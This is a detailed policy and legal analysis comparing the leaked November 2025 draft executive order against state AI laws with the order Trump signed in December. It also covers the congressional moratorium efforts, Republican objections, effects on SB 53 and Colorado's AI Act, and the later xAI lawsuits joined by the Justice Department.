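# The Leaked November 2025 Draft Order Against State AI Laws and the Order Trump Signed

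## How the draft leaked, was paused and became a signed order

On 19 November 2025 an unsigned draft of an executive order leaked from President Donald Trump's administration. The six-page draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", set out a plan to use federal lawsuits, federal grants and two federal regulators against state laws on artificial intelligence. Officials had reportedly scheduled a signing for 21 November, but the White House put the draft on hold amid objections from Democrats and many Republicans. On 11 December Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365, under the milder title "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

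An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials and agencies of the executive branch. State governments are outside that branch, so executive orders "cannot require or forbid states to do anything", as Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) wrote in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*. Removing a state law against the state's will usually requires preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. That federal law is normally a statute, or a regulation that an agency issues under a power granted by statute. A president who wants to remove state AI laws can therefore ask Congress for a preempting statute, look for an agency that already has the necessary power, or have government lawyers argue in court that the state laws are invalid. OpenAI, which wanted preemption, had told the White House in March 2025 that overriding state AI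 laws "will require an act of Congress", as the Washington Examiner (2025) reported in December.

The leaked draft singled out two state laws for criticism. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said in response to the leak that Trump "has no power to issue a royal edict canceling state laws", as quoted in Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). The Colorado AI Act of 2024 dealt with algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of protected groups by AI systems used in high-risk decisions. Colorado replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026.

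### Two failures in Congress

The White House turned to an order after its allies failed to get a moratorium through Congress in the first half of 2025. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, backed including it in that summer's tax and spending bill. Unlike ordinary preemption, which replaces state rules with federal ones, the moratorium would have removed state rules and left federal ones for later, a gap its opponents repeatedly raised.

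Its sponsors rewrote it several times. One early version would have barred states that regulated AI from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund for internet access. A later version targeted a $500 million addition to the fund, but the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that the wording probably still covered the whole programme. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then co-sponsored a five-year compromise but later opposed it, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

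On 27 June 2025, seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders asking them to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the bill. The signatories included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Brian Kemp of Georgia. Ron DeSantis of Florida, later the loudest critic, did not sign. The letter was friendly to Trump, praising the rest of the bill and endorsing American "AI dominance". But the governors wanted to protect their own states' AI laws. Arkansas had banned the creation of sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required disclosure when a person was dealing with an AI. The moratorium would have kept such protections from taking effect for ten years while states waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress".

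Conservative activists pressed senators at the same time. AP reported that one of them, Mike Davis, went on former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's podcast and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

In November the supporters tried again through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, confirmed on 17 November that Republican leaders were circulating language. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), Scalise led the drive with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then White House Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. On 18 November Trump publicly joined in with a post, reproduced in Axios' *Trump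 backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), that demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and said it could also protect children. He said this a day before the leak, so it cannot have been a concession to the uproar that followed.

### The leak of 19 November

The Information, Reuters and Semafor reported on the draft before Shakeel Hashim published its full text in the newsletter Transformer on 19 November. Under the draft, the attorney general would have 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit that would only challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would list objectionable laws and withhold some BEAD money from the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission would look for grounds to preempt state AI laws. Hashim noticed that the draft's argument about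 interstate commerce closely resembled one that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September.

The White House neither confirmed nor disowned the text. An official told reporters that any talk of an order was "speculation" until an announcement. Axios had seen both the draft and a summary of it. Its article *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* said that the draft could still change and that an order would have far less force than legislation.

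### What Republicans objected to

Democrats opposed the draft, largely as expected. Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren circulated a letter on 20 November asking colleagues to vote against any defence bill that contained a moratorium. Republican opposition mattered more because the White House needed Republican votes and the support of Republican governors. The Republicans who objected had rather different complaints.

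Some of them cared mainly about the powers of the states, usually because states could use them to protect children. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, answered the leak with "Federalism must be preserved." DeSantis went further, proposing an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida on 4 December. It included protections against deepfakes, parental oversight of children's chatbot use, a ban on AI-provided therapy and limits on what utilities could charge customers to support data centres. Four days later he wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". He added that Congress could in theory, but had offered no regulatory scheme, only a ten-year block that would amount to an "AI amnesty". Cox took a softer line. He told technology executives on 2 December that government should not dictate how they build AI, but that a company that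 gives his child a sexualised chatbot has made it the government's business (Alixel Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*).

Sanders had also spoken against preemption in November. By the week of the signing, her spokesman said that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration, which suggests that not every governor wanted a public fight over preemption. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed preemption, though his best-known remarks concerned preemption by Congress. In October he called it "crazy" to preempt states that had legislated to protect children from online exploitation or deepfake pornography, and in December he wrote that the NDAA provision "should remain OUT".

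Bannon's circle objected instead that the order was a favour to AI companies. Davis called preemption a bailout for Big Tech. Joe Allen, who covers AI on Bannon's programme, warned that Republicans would "get wrecked" at the polls if they handed the future to "the Jensen Huangs and the Elon Musks and the Sam Altmans". The argument was as much about voters as policy, and Republican strategists also kept making it to reporters that month, with the 2026 midterm elections in view.

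Much of the hostility to the draft was aimed at Sacks himself, and changing the wording on state powers would not have eased it. In *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws*, published by The Verge on 25 November, Tina Nguyen reported that every agency head with a task under the draft would have had to consult him. She listed the bodies with AI expertise that had no role in it, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House's own Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios reported more cautiously that Sacks would be involved in "the majority" of the agency work. A policy adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong a term, but still called the draft a consolidation of Sacks's power.

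### Why the White House paused

There is little documentation of the pause. On 20 November, several sources told Axios to expect a delay. The next day, Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* cited two unnamed sources who said the draft was on hold. They gave no reason, and the White House declined to comment. Trump did not sign the draft that Friday. He signed an AI order the following week, but it concerned the national laboratories rather than state law.

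Both explanations for the pause rest on inference or second-hand reports. The first is the backlash. Nguyen wrote that the revolt among Trump's supporters was enough to make the order's backers "back off temporarily". The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) said only that the delay came "amid opposition" from many in Congress, including Republicans, without saying that the opposition caused it. The second explanation is that the White House was waiting for Congress. *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited reports that officials were holding the order while lawmakers debated preemption in the NDAA. Later press accounts said Republican leaders had urged Trump to hold off for that reason. Semafor's *Trump’s AI, health care plans in limbo after leaks* (2025) described the order as something Trump might fall back on if the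 defence bill did not deliver preemption, but said it was "not entirely clear what prompted the delays".

The timing favours the second explanation. Opposition to the order was no weaker in early December than in late November, and if anything it was better organised, but the order came back within days of the defence bill ceasing to be an option. The two explanations overlap, though. Issuing an aggressive order during bipartisan negotiations would have made a preemption clause harder to sell to the Republicans who were complaining about it, and that alone was a reason to shelve the draft. No named official has said which mattered more.

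### The order returns

On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking elsewhere. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said of the dispute that "both sides are kind of dug in". Negotiators released the compromise text on Sunday 7 December without a moratorium. By then Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had reported, citing three sources, that the November order was back in play. Opponents who knew the White House thought Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, was the person most likely to talk Trump out of it, and hoped she would. On Monday 8 December Trump wrote, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week," in a post quoted in Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025). He complained that companies could not be expected to get 50 approvals every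 time they wanted to do something.

Sacks published a long defence of the plan on X the same day. It is the best evidence of what the White House was prepared to concede before the signing, and both MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-monitoring project, and Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) reported it at length. Sacks denied that the plan was an "AI amnesty" or a moratorium. He called it "a question of jurisdiction", arguing that a model developed in one state, trained in another and delivered over national networks was plainly interstate commerce. He also addressed what he called the "4 C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. He said that states would still be able to regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, that copyright would stay a federal matter, and that Washington would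 prevent censorship better than the states.

Section 8(b) of the signed order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), lists the subjects on which the White House's proposed legislation must leave state law alone: child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, with room for other topics. Sacks had announced the first two exclusions three days before the order was signed, but neither report of his post mentions the third. The order's opening section includes creators and censorship among the matters a national framework should address, but they are not listed as exclusions.

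The promise on children was also limited. Section 8(b) restricts only what the White House may propose to Congress. It does not stop the Task Force from suing over a state child safety law, although Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not push back on such laws. A commentary carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors on this point in the days before the signing. The writer based the accusation on conversations with governors' offices.

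It is uncertain where Sacks got his four headings. Davis had his own list of "four Cs", with conservatives in place of censorship, and told Bannon's audience that he was negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team. South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reports that he described the list as a concession the technology companies had come to accept. That may well be true, but Davis is claiming the credit himself, and neither man's list is dated early enough to show who borrowed from whom.

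### The two alternative drafts

In the last days before the signing, some conservatives stopped trying to block the order and tried to rewrite it instead. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* reports that three sources described this as a "family intervention". The White House had itself asked several Republican governors, whom the sources did not name, what sort of order they could accept. That week it received two alternative drafts, written with some input from right-leaning groups that work on AI and family policy.

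One of the drafts would have made "human flourishing" the primary objective of national AI policy, and defined it to include national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would also have created a Federal-State AI Working Group, with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Governors Association among its co-chairs, so that states would have taken part in discussions instead of being sued. The other draft would still have challenged states, but only over "woke state AI laws", meaning those that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised both drafts and said it was extreme to strike at all state AI laws "just because there are a few bad apples".

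Trump adopted neither. On the day of the signing, Cox was still publicly asking for an order "focused on human flourishing", according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) and KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*. The order Trump signed that Thursday, with Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Oval Office, has no working group, and its stated policy is American AI "dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It does repeat the complaint about ideological bias that motivated the "woke" draft, with Colorado's law as the example. But the Task Force may challenge any state AI law inconsistent with the dominance policy, far more than the handful of laws Hodges had in mind. The exclusions on child safety and data centres cannot clearly be credited to the alternative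 drafts either, since Sacks had already conceded both subjects that Monday.

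## What the signed order changed and what it kept

Trump kept the whole plan of the leaked draft. Both texts have nine sections in the same order, and both include the Task Force and the Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws. Both require Commerce to deny states with listed laws BEAD non-deployment funds, the money not meant for building networks, and tell other agencies to look for grants they could withhold on similar grounds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter what models output. Two White House officials must write a legislative recommendation for preempting state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) called the order "virtually identical" to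 the draft in substance. This is fair for these tools, but less so for the laws they apply to and for section 8.

| Section | Leaked draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Criticism of SB 53 and the Colorado AI Act; "fear-based regulatory capture" charge | Criticism of the Colorado AI Act only; work with Congress; framework "must forbid" conflicting state laws; goals on children, censorship, copyright and communities |
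| 2. Policy | AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome, uniform" national framework | Same, without "uniform" |
| 3. Task Force | 30 days; any state AI law open to challenge | 30 days; only laws inconsistent with section 2 |
| 4. Commerce evaluation | 90 days; laws that conflict with section 1 | 90 days; "onerous" laws that conflict with section 2; optional list of laws that promote innovation |
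| 5(a). BEAD | 90 days; no non-deployment funds for states with listed laws | 90 days; no non-deployment funds for states with listed "onerous" laws |
| 5(b). Other grants | "Immediate steps" to review grants; no role for the Special Advisor | Review in consultation with the Special Advisor; no "immediate steps" |
| 6. FCC | Proceeding within 90 days of Commerce's list | No change |
| 7. FTC | Policy statement within 90 days | No change of substance |
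| 8. Legislation | Special Advisor and legislative affairs director as authors; no exclusions | Special Advisor and science adviser as authors; three named exclusions and "other topics" |
| 9. General provisions | Standard legal clauses | No change of substance |

The signed order kept the deadlines the same length as in the draft, so the pause in November delayed the plan by only about three weeks. The deadlines ran from the signing, which made the Task Force due by 10 January 2026 and the Commerce evaluation, the BEAD notice and the FTC statement due by 11 March. The FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list, so a late list delays the FCC too. Neither text has a deadline for the grant reviews or the legislative recommendation.

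### The case against the states

Most of the rewriting is in section 1, which gives the reasons for the order. The draft described SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It also blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting such laws. Regulatory capture is an industry's control over its own regulators, so these proponents were supposedly stoking fear of AI to get rules that suited them. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) calls the draft "as much a political screed as a policy document".

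The White House cut the draft's references to California, catastrophic risk and regulatory capture from the signed order. Bullock saw this as a small win for people worried about dangerous AI systems. The administration had taken such risks quite seriously in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and the draft would have reversed that position. The White House also cut the claim that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills, but Sacks repeated it at the signing ceremony (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

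The signed order softens the draft's criticism of Colorado's law but extends it to other states. According to the draft, the law might force AI models to produce false results and "to embed DEI in their programming" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The signed order keeps the claim about false results but drops the reference to DEI. Just before the Colorado example, it adds a broader accusation that state laws are "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models". Section 1 also adds the complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders, which the draft had included only among the Task Force's legal grounds. As the law firm Moore & Van Allen noticed, neither text mentions the comprehensive AI law in Republican-led Texas.

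The draft's denunciation of SB 53 in section 1 mattered because section 4 told Commerce to identify laws that conflict with "the policy set forth in section 1". Officials following that instruction could hardly have left SB 53 off the list. *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, nonetheless treats sections 1 and 2 of the draft as statements of policy with no legal effect. The signed order changed the standard for Commerce's list to section 2, a single sentence that names no state and no law. Bullock's commentary on the signed order mistakenly gives the standard as section 1.

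### Which laws the tools can reach

The signed order limits which state AI laws the Task Force can challenge, but the limit probably has little practical effect. The draft made challenging state AI laws the Task Force's only job and didn't limit which ones. The signed order confines it to laws "inconsistent with the policy set forth in section 2", which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Almost any state law that costs an AI company money is arguably inconsistent with that policy. Only laws that impose no requirements on AI companies, such as one creating a state fund for AI research, are clearly safe, and the Justice Department had little reason to sue over those anyway. The grounds for a lawsuit did not change. The Task Force can still argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise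 unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment.

Neither text defines a "State AI law". In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the term to cover laws written specifically about AI, and therefore advised clients that the Task Force was unlikely to challenge state privacy or biometrics laws, even though those also affect AI companies.

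The word "onerous" is the other apparent limit. In the draft it appeared only in the heading of section 4, and the instruction underneath covered any law that conflicted with the policy. The White House moved the word from the heading to the instruction, so Commerce must now identify "onerous laws that conflict" with section 2. On a strict reading, a law must meet both conditions, so Commerce could leave out a law that conflicts with the policy if it decides the burden is too light. However, the order doesn't define "onerous", and an official who considers every conflicting law onerous would produce the same list as under the draft.

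The word "onerous" has a clearer use in section 5(a), on BEAD money. The draft would have cut off funds from states with any AI laws "identified pursuant to section 4". The signed order lets Commerce name state laws that promote AI innovation alongside the ones it objects to, so under the draft's wording a state could have lost money over a law that Commerce had praised. Limiting the penalty to "onerous" laws avoids this. The clause on good laws otherwise does little, since Commerce does not have to use it and a state gets nothing for being named.

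The milder wording applies only to BEAD non-deployment funds, a one-off sum that Bullock estimates at more than $21 billion. Section 5(b), which covers all other discretionary grants, does not use it. Under that section, agencies consider grant conditions aimed at any state AI law that "conflicts with the policy of this order". Most of the money falls under Section 5(b), since the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars in grants every year and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. Bullock expects, however, that agencies will be unable to apply the conditions to most of this discretionary money.

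A state that already has a conflicting law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) quotes the draft's version, under which the agreement would have applied "during any year" in which the state received the money. The signed order replaces this with the grant's "performance period", the time set for the funded work. The new wording suits a grant contract better, but a performance period can last several years, so the change is not obviously a concession to states.

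The signed order strengthened section 5(b) by requiring agencies to review their grants "in consultation with" Sacks, the Special Advisor. The draft had let them do this without him, so Nguyen's November report that every agency head with a task under the draft would have to consult him was not quite right. Bullock doubted that one busy man could meaningfully check every agency's work, but thought his involvement might make agencies a little more willing to withhold funds. However, the White House also removed the demand for "immediate steps", although Gibson Dunn's summary of the signed order still includes it.

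### What the White House may ask of Congress

In the draft, Trump's administration "will act" to ensure a national standard. In the signed order, it "must act with the Congress", and the executive measures are for the period "until such a national standard exists". The signed wording is closer to the constitutional position on preemption. However, the measures do not expire, and nothing in the order makes them depend on progress in Congress.

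The next sentence of the signed order's section 1 is harsher than anything the draft says about the national standard. Under it, the eventual framework "must forbid" any state law that conflicts with the order's policy. The test is conflict with a president's stated policy rather than with a federal statute, and Congress would have to turn that policy into law. The draft's section 8 had already called for a similar bill, but the signed order states this aim twice.

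The order then lists four goals for the federal framework: protecting children, preventing censorship, respecting copyright and safeguarding communities. These goals do not reserve anything for the states. A federal copyright rule that overrode every state law on the subject would be consistent with them.

The White House also changed who writes the legislative recommendation. The draft assigned it to the Special Advisor and the director of the Office of Legislative Affairs, who handles the president's dealings with Congress. The signed order keeps Sacks, the Special Advisor, but replaces the director with Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, who also runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This partly addresses critics' complaint that the draft gave that office no role. Critics had made a similar complaint about the National Institute of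 Standards and Technology, but the signed order removed even the draft's citation of the institute's governing statute as one basis for the Commerce evaluation.

Smaller edits to the description of the framework probably mean little. The signed order drops the word "uniform" from section 2, but section 8 still requires the recommendation to establish a "uniform" federal framework. The order also calls it a "policy" framework instead of a "regulatory" one. Bullock warns against taking such language at face value, because supporters of preemption have come to use "federal framework" as a more popular name for removing state laws.

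The exclusions in section 8(b) are the largest addition. They limit only what Sacks and Kratsios, or whoever holds their posts, may propose to Congress about "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on the listed subjects. Congress can still preempt those laws, the Task Force can sue over them, Commerce can list them as onerous, and agencies can set grant conditions based on them. The Center for American Progress points out that a ban on such lawsuits and funding conditions "would have been an easy inclusion". Moore & Van Allen misread the section when they told clients that state laws on the listed subjects "will not be subject to a preemption challenge".

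Under section 8(b), the recommendation must leave alone state laws on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, "other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The grammar is awkward, but the exception most likely means that the White House may still propose changes to permitting rules that apply to all sorts of construction, including data centres. Sacks had promised that preemption "would not force communities to host data centers they don't want", but a general permitting reform that limited local power to refuse projects could do that without breaching the section.

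The order went further than Sacks had on child safety. His post promised to spare "generally applicable" state laws, such as those that require online platforms to protect children from predators. That promise did not clearly cover a law written only for chatbots, which is not generally applicable. Section 8(b) covers such a law if it relates to child safety, because the section excludes "State AI laws" on that subject. The last exclusion, "other topics as shall be determined", lets the White House add subjects, but the order leaves open who decides and when.

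Section 8 of the leaked draft is one sentence long and has no exclusions, and Morrison Foerster, Gibson Dunn and Moore & Van Allen all describe the limits in the signed order as new. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast gives a misleading account of this. Its *Summary of Differences Between Draft and Final AI Executive Order* says that both versions contained exclusions and that the signed order "tightens and expands" the list. Its *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* even describes a "draft carve-out" for data centres that the White House supposedly weakened by adding the permitting exception. The mistake makes the main concession of those three weeks look like a minor edit, and implies that the White House had thought of child safety before the leak. Bullock was surprised that it had not, since even the final version of the summer's moratorium had tried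 to exempt state laws on "child online safety".

### Three laws under both texts

The practical difference between the texts is clearest in particular laws. Reed Smith's *Threading the needle draft EO would unravel the state AI patchwork* identified the draft's main targets as laws with "disclosure, reporting, or output-altering requirements". SB 53 has the first two kinds of requirement, and the White House believes the Colorado AI Act has the third.

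Under the draft, Commerce would almost certainly have listed SB 53. Section 1 condemned the law, section 4 used section 1 as its standard, and Commerce had to list any law that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. California would then have lost its BEAD non-deployment funds, to the extent federal law allowed. The FCC would also have considered a disclosure standard that preempted conflicting state laws, which Bullock took to mean SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act. Only the FTC's policy statement was irrelevant to SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not alter a model's outputs.

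The signed order keeps all of those routes open, and no exclusion covers safety frameworks or incident reports. But officials now have room to leave SB 53 alone, because they could reasonably find that it is not onerous. Bullock notes that every frontier developer already writes and publishes safety protocols of the kind it requires. He judged that the changes made SB 53 a "merely probable" target, where before it had been a "virtually certain" one.

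The revision changed almost nothing for the Colorado AI Act. The Act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, healthcare and financial services. Both texts criticise it by name and tell Commerce to list laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs". In Gibson Dunn's example, a hiring tool adjusts its choice of best candidate to comply with a state discrimination law, and the White House regards the adjusted answer as less truthful than the original. The FTC statement in section 7 rests on the same idea, and none of the exclusions protects the Act. Bullock doubted that the Act belonged in this category, because it prohibited only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact and did not require any false output.

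The Colorado Act was also not yet in force when Trump criticised it. According to Clark Hill's *What Does Trump’s AI Executive Order Mean for Colorado’s AI Act*, state legislators had already postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 after heavy lobbying by technology companies. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

State laws that protect children from chatbots gained the most from the changes. For example, a state might bar chatbots from sexual conversations with minors and require companies to publish how they respond when a child mentions suicide. The draft would have treated this law like any other AI law. The Task Force could have challenged it, Commerce could have treated the publication rule as compelled speech, and the White House's proposed bill could have preempted the entire law. Under the signed order, the bill must not preempt the law if it is otherwise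 lawful. The state could still face a lawsuit and funding conditions, and its only assurance against them is Sacks's statement at the signing that "we're not pushing back on that".

Morrison Foerster said that California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions might appear on Commerce's list. Some conservative commentators replied to such worries that agencies would choose not to pursue child safety laws. Bullock thought this might be hard to sustain, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could rewrite many of the laws that the White House most dislikes to fit it. By June 2026, states were pressing ahead with rules on how chatbots interact with children and on what developers must do to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). If a state put both into one law, the child safety exclusion would cover only the rules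 on chatbots and children.

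## Whether the order's tools can override state law

An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so every tool in the signed order must draw its legal authority from another source. The lawsuits must rest on the Constitution or an existing federal rule, the funding conditions on the statutes behind the grants, and the FCC and FTC actions on powers Congress has already given those agencies. The leaked draft relied on the same sources and would have met the same objections. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still treated as unsettled whether the Task Force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress legislated.

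### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that this power limits what states may do even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Both the leaked draft and the signed order list interstate commerce first among the Task Force's grounds for suing, and Bullock read this as a reference to the argument Andreessen Horowitz published in September 2025.

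That argument starts from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case which held that a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz adds that laws such as New York's RAISE Act heavily burden interstate commerce and "are unlikely" to make the state's residents much safer. If both claims are true, a court should strike the laws down.

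The claim about safety is the weakest part of the argument. Bullock calls it a policy judgment that New York's legislature evidently did not share. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Bullock reads *Ross* as generally confining the doctrine to laws that deliberately favour a state's own businesses, and says that even supporters of the argument typically admit the AI laws do not do this. *Pike* also gives them little support, because Arizona had required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state purely to benefit its growers, and the Court noted that the case did not involve a safety law.

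Supporters can reply that *Ross* left the *Pike* test in place, and six of the nine justices in *Ross* said they would keep it. A court could still weigh a safety law's burdens against its benefits. But to strike the law down, a judge would have to find that the legislature was badly wrong about safety, which few judges are likely to do. The argument looks especially weak against SB 53, because frontier developers already write the kind of documents it requires, so the extra burden is small. But Bullock thinks a state would probably lose if it put costly rules on outside developers and exempted its own.

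The Task Force's other named ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, is limited because few federal AI regulations exist. Companies could have sued on this ground without the government's help, but in November 2025 Bullock knew of none that had done so against the best-known state AI laws.

### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including free speech, vagueness and equal protection. Another of the six was a version of the commerce argument. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that xAI claimed the Act regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.

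The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts how states may treat people differently by race or sex. The department's announcement did not mention interstate commerce.

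The government argued that the Act made companies liable for unintended differences in how their systems affected protected groups. It said companies would have to adjust those systems with race and sex in mind to avoid liability, so Colorado was in effect making them discriminate. The government treated the Act's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" as further proof.

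The claim that liability would lead companies to treat applicants differently by race is open to dispute. A company that finds a disparity might instead fix it by dropping a bad data source. Bullock had also pointed out that the Act covered only "unlawful" differences. But the government argues in its complaint that companies had to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness", so a cautious company would treat every disparity as a violation. The exemption for diversity was probably harder for Colorado to defend.

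The federal government had a procedural reason to choose equal protection. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies the case's public importance, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let it join on that basis the same day. But a ruling that Colorado's Act violated equal protection would not threaten SB 53, which has nothing to do with protected groups.

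No court has ruled on whether the order's tools can override state law. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted the parties' request to freeze enforcement of Colorado's AI law, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the new law replaces the broad anti-discrimination framework with narrower transparency requirements. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets people correct wrong personal data used in automated decisions about them.

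Colorado may have moved faster because of the lawsuit, but the Act was in trouble before xAI sued. Legislators had already postponed it. According to Bullock, Polis, a Democrat who had signed the Act, disliked it so much that he supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

The replacement did not end the case, because the April freeze also covers any law that replaced the Act that session. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of Colorado's final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not enforce the law for anything that happens before the 14th day after the court rules on that request, and the wording of the freeze is not limited to xAI. Colorado still had only an interim draft of the rules on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, expected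 the final version only shortly before January. As of 16 November the docket showed no motion from xAI, and the only new activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. The new law will therefore probably take effect while the attorney general cannot enforce it, although nobody has yet shown a court any legal flaw in it.

xAI also sued Minnesota, on 27 July, over a ban on AI tools that make realistic fake nude images of real people. This was a free speech case. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that it took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

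The trial judge refused to block the ban, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court gave no reasons in its one-sentence decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so the decision is not evidence for the commerce argument. The Justice Department's filing casts doubt on Sacks's assurance that the administration would not push back on child safety laws, since Minnesota said it had passed the ban to fight a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material made with products like xAI's.

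### The broadband money

The case for withholding BEAD money starts with the Commerce Department's control of the programme. Congress created BEAD in 2021, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs it, divided the money among 56 states and territories in 2023. In June 2025 NTIA restructured the programme and withdrew its approval for spending on anything other than building networks. Commerce can argue that it may set terms before releasing the remaining money, and that a term about AI laws serves BEAD's purpose. The order requires the BEAD notice to support the second argument by describing how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks and the applications that run on them.

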